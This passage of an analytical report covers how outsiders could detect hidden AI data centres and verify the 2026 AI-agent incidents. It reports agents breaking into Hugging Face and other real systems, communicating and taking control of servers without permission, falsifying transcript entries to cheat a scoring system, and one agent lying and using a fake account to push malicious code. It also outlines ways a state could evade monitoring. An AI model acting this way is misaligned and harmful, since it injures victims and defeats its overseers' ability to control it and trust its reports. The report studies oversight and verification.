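An electricity company's records would show large new customers almost at once, including many sites below 10 MW. However, the reporting state can usually control or falsify these records, and a site with its own power plant may not appear in them.

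Sensors that measure power quality might avoid the need for those records. Computer power supplies distort the smooth rise and fall of alternating current, and demand fluctuates when thousands of chips start and stop together during training. A sensor on a nearby part of the grid could detect these effects within seconds, but the state could remove the sensor or smooth the site's demand with batteries and filters. A neighbouring country on the same grid could monitor only effects that travel farther, such as small changes in frequency. On a grid carrying 300 gigawatts, a 10 MW site would be one thirty-thousandth of the load, and its effect would be lost in ordinary variation. No established figure seems to exist for the smallest site that such sensors could find.

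### Chip-supply records

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips or the memory and machinery needed to produce them, so analysts can estimate production from sales and company reports. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate in which Epoch traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributes another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners.

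This method has no minimum site size, because it counts missing chips regardless of where they are. But it doesn't show their location, and sales figures usually arrive months after the chips leave the factory. The gaps in the count are also large compared with what a secret project would need. If 1% of the 20.2 million chips disappeared, they could fill about 20 sites of 10,000 chips each.

A state could smuggle chips or buy them through front companies, and one with its own chip industry could understate production. Scher and Thiergart still recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres. That seems right for new chips, at least if inspectors can enter the factories, but tracking is less useful for the millions of chips already sold.

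### Signals collection and national technical means

Intelligence agencies can also intercept communications or break into computer systems. An intercepted message could reveal a project of any size within minutes, but the agencies might never intercept one. A careful state would encrypt its messages, isolate the site from outside networks and limit who knows about it.

The results are also hard to use in public. When the United States accused China of a nuclear test, Norwegian scientists could examine the seismic signal for themselves. They could not have examined an intercepted phone call whose source an agency wanted to protect.

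Satellites and signals collection are both national technical means, a state's own remote methods of checking another state's conduct. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's national technical means or impede them through deliberate concealment. An AI agreement could include similar protection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to limit AI training. The agreement would support each country's independent efforts to verify compliance.

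The proposed agreement sets limits far too low for satellites alone to verify. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval for those above 10²², and prohibit groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. The 10 MW sites that satellites can reliably find have over 600 times as many chips, so the plan also relies on chip tracking, inspections and whistleblowers.

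*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for months. One layer uses security features in the chips, and two use outside devices to monitor the chips' data traffic or measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Satellite images only supplement these layers.

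Baker and colleagues think each layer could eventually verify compliance by itself. For now, a determined state could probably get round the three technical layers, which still need a lot of research. National intelligence is the layer a country might be able to use without the other side's consent, but they say its effectiveness is unclear and third parties would have difficulty checking its findings.

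### How much of the world's AI computing is on the public map?

Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025 with 13 American sites, which had about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). By July 2026 it listed more than 60 sites with about 27% of capacity, and only three of the top 60 were in China (Liang 2026, *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*). It now covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch estimated on 3 December that this was 46% of the world's capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

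More than half of the world's AI computing may therefore be missing from the best public map, even though most owners are probably not trying to hide it. The map also covers the United States better than other countries, so the small number of Chinese sites on it partly reflects where Epoch has looked. Intelligence agencies presumably know of more sites but do not publish a list.

For the sites it covers, Epoch expects about 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the real figure is probably between 71 and 140 MW. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. Epoch first put a Microsoft site in Wisconsin at 1.5 GW, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size, because it had applied its cooling tower model to a different type of equipment.

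### From power to training operations

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, shows how much such estimates can reveal. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) identifies four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling, estimates their combined IT power at 286 MW, and concludes that three were running. One image seemed to show water vapour above a cooling tower, and another showed coloured "ghosts" around fans, a sign that the blades were turning.

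If the four buildings are about equal, the three in use have roughly 215 MW. Epoch's general formula for converting power into chips is

number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × overheads)

where the overheads cover the rest of the servers and the network. Cottier and Bye used Huawei's estimated sales to infer which chips were inside. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs, which implies about 1.9 kilowatts per chip with overheads. In computing speed, this equals 81,000 H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

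The next step is to estimate how much training these chips could do:

operations = H100-equivalents × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × share of peak speed × seconds

An H100 can perform at most 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second with 8-bit numbers, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. The shares of peak speed and the training times in this table are illustrative assumptions.

| Quantity | Low | Central | High |
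|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 36,000 | 81,000 | 141,000 |
| Share of peak speed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Training time | 30 days | 90 days | 180 days |
| Operations | 3.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |

The highest result is nearly 50 times the lowest. Either extreme would occur only if every error pushed the estimate in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the likely range is about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations.

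Even this assumes that the whole site trained a single model. Horinger probably serves many customers. If a quarter of the site trained the model, the central estimate would fall to 0.9 × 10²⁶, just below the 10²⁶ threshold in California's law. An observer could not tell from the site's power alone whether a model exceeded the threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates have typically been too high. In a comment on backslashN's Shortform (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, Vladimir Nesov said he had previously guessed 3 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Opus 4 models. He has now halved his estimate of the chips involved, from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000, though he thinks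 the company's strongest models may well have exceeded 10²⁶ operations. Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but not how it divides them between training, experiments and customers.

Anthropic's figure is also self-reported. Outsiders cannot check it, and the company benefits from looking efficient. But since June it has recommended lowering the regulatory threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs, which its co-founder Sam McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that he also said relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules.

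### Would outsiders find a hidden project?

Outside observers would probably find a very large secret data centre. A site with 100,000 H100s would need about 150 MW of power, as well as equipment to remove the heat. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months to plan and build, which gives satellites many chances to photograph the work. The operator would also have to acquire the chips, and those purchases might be noticed.

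Several weak methods used together can have a good chance of finding a hidden data centre. If four methods each had a 50% chance of finding it, and their failures were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. The real figure would be lower because the failures would not be independent: a state that hid the building well would probably also hide its power supply and chip purchases.

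Smaller projects would be much harder to detect. A 10 MW site with 10,000 H100-equivalents running at 30% of peak speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 195 days. That is more than most of this year's Claude models needed for training, and a building of that size is near the limit of what satellites can reliably find. A secret project would also need computing for experiments and staff who know how to train such a model. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that as dangerous models require less computing, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcement to fail.

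A state could also split training across several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could train a large model together. Slow connections between the sites would make training less efficient, but that may not matter much to a government that mainly wants to avoid detection.

Running a finished model takes far less computing than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold a copy of a one-terabyte model. At 1.5 kilowatts each, they would draw 24 kilowatts, about 1/400 of the power of a 10-megawatt site. Satellites are unlikely to detect a stolen or escaped model running on that little power.

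### What a busy site reveals about an incident

Observation from outside is most useful for contradicting claims about buildings. If a government denied having a large AI data centre, a photograph of the cooling towers and substation could be enough to disprove this. If it said it had shut the whole site down after an incident, spinning fans and rising vapour a week later would be strong evidence that it had not.

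Claims about a particular model are much harder to check. The operator could stop the model and use the same chips for other customers, so the site would look as busy as before. Or it could switch the building off and run a copy of the model elsewhere, so the cold building would be evidence for a false report that the model had stopped.

Most incidents would also change a site's power use too little to notice. If 1,000 copies of an AI agent each occupied a whole H100 while attacking computers abroad, they would draw about 1.5 MW, less than 1% of the estimated IT power in use at Horinger. AI data centres' power use typically averages 60% to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a change that small would not stand out.

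Even a perfect measurement of power would not identify what the chips were doing. A caesium-137 peak on an air filter can be traced to a particular radionuclide, but a megawatt of heat is the same whether the chips are being used to attack a foreign hospital or to translate documents. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan considers even the amount of computing used in training an insufficient guide to what a model can do, because algorithms are improving so quickly.

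## Evidence of AI incidents from victims, networks and outside evaluators

Satellites can show that a data centre is busy, but the best evidence of what an AI system did is usually in computer records. The developer holds some of these, and the victim or companies whose services the system used hold others. The same questions apply to these records as to a radiation station's: who noticed the event first, who controlled the record, whether the record identified the source, and whether its holder could publish it over objections.

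Two incidents from July 2026 provide unusually detailed evidence. In the first, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the second, an agent that a British government institute was testing tried to get malicious code into a real software project.

### Hugging Face noticed first

The public first learned of the break-in from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. The company's monitoring system, which uses AI to pick out real threats among routine alerts, had detected the intruder earlier that week. Hugging Face could tell that an AI agent had run the whole attack, but not which model the agent used. The company had reported the attack to the police.

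OpenAI's August technical report shows that staff had seen agents misbehaving since May. They did not realise until 20 July that those agents might have attacked Hugging Face.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to a test in which agents are communicating without permission. They let it continue. |
| 5 July | OpenAI staff find that agents have taken control of an internal server, and shut it down. |
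| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts them off on the last day. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its own data. |
| 19 July | A new alert reveals suspicious activity on OpenAI's systems. |
| 20 July | The two companies compare records and find the connection. |
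| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

In its first announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity "internally". This is true only in the narrow sense that the alert of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own systems. By then, the attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier and had been public for three days.

Hugging Face's log contained more than 17,000 events, and OpenAI had no control over it. Such a log typically records each action, its time and the network address it came from. But the address often belongs to a rented computer or to another victim. OpenAI's agents had sent some of their traffic through outside services, so the log did not directly identify OpenAI as the source.

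The companies made the connection by matching details. OpenAI had found Hugging Face access credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and said that the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its own investigation. This is strong evidence of the connection, because those details are very unlikely to have appeared in both companies' records by chance. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name without help, but it did not publicly identify OpenAI in the week after the attack. If the agents had belonged to a government that wanted to hide the incident, that government would not have volunteered the matching details from its own records.

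Hugging Face did not need anyone's permission to publish. Its brief notice of 16 July came five days before OpenAI's admission, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI then contributed to Hugging Face's later account of the attack, a 23-page report described by Fortune (2026), and brought Hugging Face into a programme that gives defenders special access to its models. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had meant no harm. The companies' cooperation probably made the later account more accurate, but the earlier notice is better independent evidence.

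### Victims who never noticed

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs. It found that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, the first in April. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the break-ins, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

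In this case the developer noticed the incidents first, held the only records that could identify the source, and decided whether to tell anyone. It announced the incidents on 30 July, about three months after the earliest one. A company or government that wanted to keep such incidents secret would probably have succeeded.

When a radiation detector finds nothing, analysts can work out what that means because they know its detection limit. Whether a victim notices an AI incident depends on how carefully it monitors its systems, and few organisations are as well equipped to do this as Hugging Face. A lack of complaints is therefore weak evidence that an AI system has stayed within the limits set for it.

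### A government institute reports on itself

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before and after their release. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise in July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations without AISI's approval. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

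In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a project on GitHub, a site where developers share and discuss software. The first person known to have objected was Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his CV. He posted a public warning. The agent denied it, then created a second account in the name of a German engineer and used it to support the denial. Demir told Reuters (2026) that he had thought the agent was human "because it was clearly lying to me". The project's maintainer sided with him and rejected the code.

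Demir's warning probably came before AISI knew anything was wrong. On 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and staff stopped every run within an hour. By then the agent had already argued with Demir from two accounts. Willison (2026), a software developer's blog, reproduces AISI's 34.5-hour timeline of the episode, which marks the public warning.

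GitHub had its own record of the incident because it had suspended one of the agent's accounts for creating malicious repositories and the agent had appealed, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). But neither GitHub's public pages nor Demir's warning identified a government laboratory, and the agent had used Tor, which hides where internet traffic comes from. Without AISI's admission, the incident would have looked like an ordinary hacking attempt by a person.

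AISI announced the incident on 4 August, a week after discovering it, but withheld the names of Demir and the project. Reuters published them on 20 August. By then, AISI and GitHub had removed material that the agent had left on the site, which protected other users but also deprived outsiders of evidence they could have used to check the official account. Reuters relied on archived copies of the GitHub discussion and on emails from the time, much as Wood and colleagues relied on a public website's copies of the Chernobyl readings.

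Outside records make it unlikely that the summer's incidents were publicity stunts to show off powerful new models, a possibility some commentators raised, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A student with no connection to AISI complained while AISI's test was still running, and Hugging Face went to the police before it knew who had attacked it.

Outsiders can check the main GitHub episode fairly well, but they depend much more on AISI for the total of 19 actions and the finding that no real harm resulted. Anthropic also had some access and planned its own assessment of the transcripts (Anthropic). In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October, it called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". This is useful support for AISI's account, because a developer has little reason to exaggerate its own model's faults.

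AISI could also rerun the event, which is impossible with a radioactive release. It replayed the scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which it published on 23 October. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make the model attack less often. A replay can test an official explanation, such as a claim that the model mistook a real person for part of an exercise. But a replay requires the same model, the same instructions and a similar set-up, and usually only the developer or its chosen partners have all three.

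### Decoys and scans

A decoy system, or honeypot, is a computer that looks useful to an attacker but has no legitimate users. Almost any attempt to log in is therefore suspicious, just as any ruthenium-106 on an air filter is. The decoy's owner controls the record of these attempts and can publish it.

Decoys work best against agents that search widely. One of the Anthropic models scanned roughly 9,000 targets before it found a way into a real company's application. If it had chosen them at random, and one in every 10,000 possible targets were a decoy, the chance of its touching at least one would have been

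1 − (1 − 1/10,000)⁹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59, or 59%.

An agent that directly targets one company, as OpenAI's agents did once they had settled on Hugging Face, may never touch a decoy. Identifying the intruder is also difficult. Very fast, varied responses may suggest an AI agent, and a decoy can contain hidden instructions that a language model might follow but a person would ignore. These signs may show that a model was involved, but not who was running it.

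### Outages and false alarms

Research groups and internet companies measure outages by regularly sending small test messages to addresses around the world and recording which ones answer. They also monitor the routes networks use to reach each other. If a region loses its connection, they can often tell within minutes when and where it happened, and the government there cannot easily stop them. But they learn little about the cause, because a cut cable, a faulty update and an attack can all make the same addresses stop answering. Dose-rate stations have a similar problem, because rain can raise their readings just as a release of radioactive material can.

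People can easily suspect AI when computer systems fail, as they did during a run of outages in November 2026. Between 11 and 17 November, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency all had failures, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

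Clusters like this are less surprising than they look. Suppose large outages occur at random, once a week on average. The chance of five or more in any particular week is only about 0.4%, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%, and the quieter weeks do not make the news.

AI may still have contributed indirectly. Organisations have been hurrying to repair software flaws that AI has found, and hasty repairs can cause new failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such a repair for the NSA's outage. Outside measurements could confirm that some of these services had stopped, but they couldn't confirm this explanation, because the evidence for it is in the agency's own records.

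### Pooling many reports

An agency that receives reports from hundreds of victims can see that attacks are increasing or that several have the same origin, while a single victim may see only an odd login. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency found that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new type.

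Japan appears to have had a steep rise of this kind. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Part of the increase could come from victims becoming more alert or more willing to report, but that alone would not easily explain an eightfold rise in half a year.

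Pooled reports are therefore good evidence of a general trend. They are much weaker evidence about a particular government or developer, because many attackers use the same open models or buy access to a company's model from illicit resellers. If one escaped system added 20 attacks to those 830, nobody would notice the increase in the total. Investigators would have to find a link between the 20, such as a shared storage account.

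### Incident databases

Public databases collect AI incidents from many countries, but most of their information comes from news reports. For example, the OECD's entry on the AISI test, *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026), is dated 20 August, the day of the Reuters story and 16 days after AISI's own announcement. Software wrote the entry's summary, which wrongly states that a British government laboratory developed the AI, when AISI had only tested it.

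The entry also classifies the event as an incident rather than a hazard, although AISI had found no real-world harm. The software counted the deception itself as harm. That is defensible, but a government comparing national totals would need to know the event was counted on that basis.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* is more careful, naming the developers correctly and marking the claims as reported. But it dates the start of the activity to 26 July, a day later than AISI does. Neither entry independently confirms AISI's account, since both are based on information from AISI and the journalists who followed up its announcement.

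Databases would be more useful as a check if they were compiled from separate sources. Analysts could then estimate how many incidents were missing from all of them. Suppose developers report 40 incidents, victims report 30, and 10 are on both lists. If the two lists are independent, then

total incidents ≈ 40 × 30 ÷ 10 = 120,

of which only 60 are on either list. Two databases that draw on the same newspapers will share far more entries than this, so the same formula would make them look nearly complete. Anthropic's incident in April could not have appeared in any news-based database before the end of July, because nobody outside the company knew about it.

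### Employees who speak out

An employee can reveal an incident that left no trace outside the company. According to OpenAI's technical report, one of its teams saw an agent using the internet without permission in May, and on-call responders found agents communicating through an improvised message board in June. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise how significant these findings were. If one of those employees had contacted an outside authority, it could have learned of the problem weeks before the attack.

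But an employee has to understand what they are seeing and be willing to risk reporting it. If ten people know about an incident and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one will is about 40%. With 100 people, it is over 99%. These figures assume that people decide independently, but colleagues who fear the same employer tend to stay silent together. Only a small number of OpenAI's staff used the research model that was mainly responsible for the July attack, so there were few potential witnesses.

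California's whistleblower protection would not help someone in a secret government programme, who could go to prison for contacting a foreign authority. A whistleblower may also be mistaken or hold a grudge. Their account is strongest when they bring documents that match a victim's logs.

### What METR could see at OpenAI

An outside evaluator can examine far more than a victim can, but only on terms the developer accepts. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the Hugging Face attack with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators learned in six days at OpenAI's offices in July and August.

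Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also corrected OpenAI's first explanation, given in July, that the agents were trying to obtain solutions to the test. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents were mainly trying to find out how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat. Hugging Face could not have established this from its own log.

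The limits were considerable. OpenAI chose the period, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the break-in to its own systems on 19 July. The agreed scope also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards and response worked. METR's own standard for a full investigation calls for looking for the cause in the model's training and assessing whether the developer's remedies would work. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

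The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. At first they worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI provided a much larger set. To test that set, they picked 100 messages at random and looked in it for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in the set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good check for accidental omissions but is less reliable for deliberate ones, because OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

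About 7% of the transcripts also contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments in fooling the scoring system. By 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents had gained control of the system that stored them. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the messages, but could not rule it out. Radiation analysts also have to consider tampering, but only by people, not by the material they are measuring.

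The investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI to read it, using GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors and sometimes described the agents too charitably. The investigators did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. They also could not replay the incident with the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated.

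Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The private version had more than 100 direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted it, nothing important to their conclusions was removed. They also admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about the text. They stand by their findings, and the detail in the report gives good reason to take them seriously. But an investigator with legal powers, like those who examine air crashes, would not depend on companies for invitations.

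### Evaluators who stay

Later agreements give evaluators more time and access. For its own incidents, Anthropic initially gave METR eight weeks, transcripts from outside the incident period, and access to staff who were free to share confidential information. Anthropic was still analysing those incidents and AISI's as of its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026).

Anthropic went further on 15 October. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), six METR staff now have access similar to employees'. Anthropic compares them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. It cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

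In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay before publication. Although it can only request a delay, an evaluator that hopes to renew its agreement has a reason to accept. A month's delay would matter little for a study of why a model misbehaved, but it could matter a great deal if the model were still attacking computers abroad.

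These evaluators depend on their hosts much as a CTBTO station depends on the country where it stands. Russia could stop its stations from transmitting in 2019, and a company can end an agreement or refuse to renew it. The important difference is that no stream of records leaves OpenAI or Anthropic under the terms they have announced. Takasaki's spectra went to Vienna while the station was still measuring, before anyone had decided whether the results were embarrassing. An AI evaluator instead reads the records on the company's terms, writes a report and then lets the company check it for confidential material.

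Marked redactions help because readers know that something is missing, as they did when the Russian stations stopped sending data. A gap in the data a company supplies is harder to notice. Resident evaluators are more likely to find one than visitors who stay for six days, because they can see what a normal month looks like and ask why a particular week is different.

To trust these evaluators, a foreign government would need them to be independent of their own governments as well as of the company. Most of them are American, and the US government could probably stop them from publishing details of an incident that it had classified. It would find Britain's AISI harder to silence, but AISI needs American companies' permission to test their unreleased models, and the British government might not want to embarrass an ally. The agreements also cover only two companies. An AI system that a government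 runs in secret would have no resident evaluators unless that government invited them.
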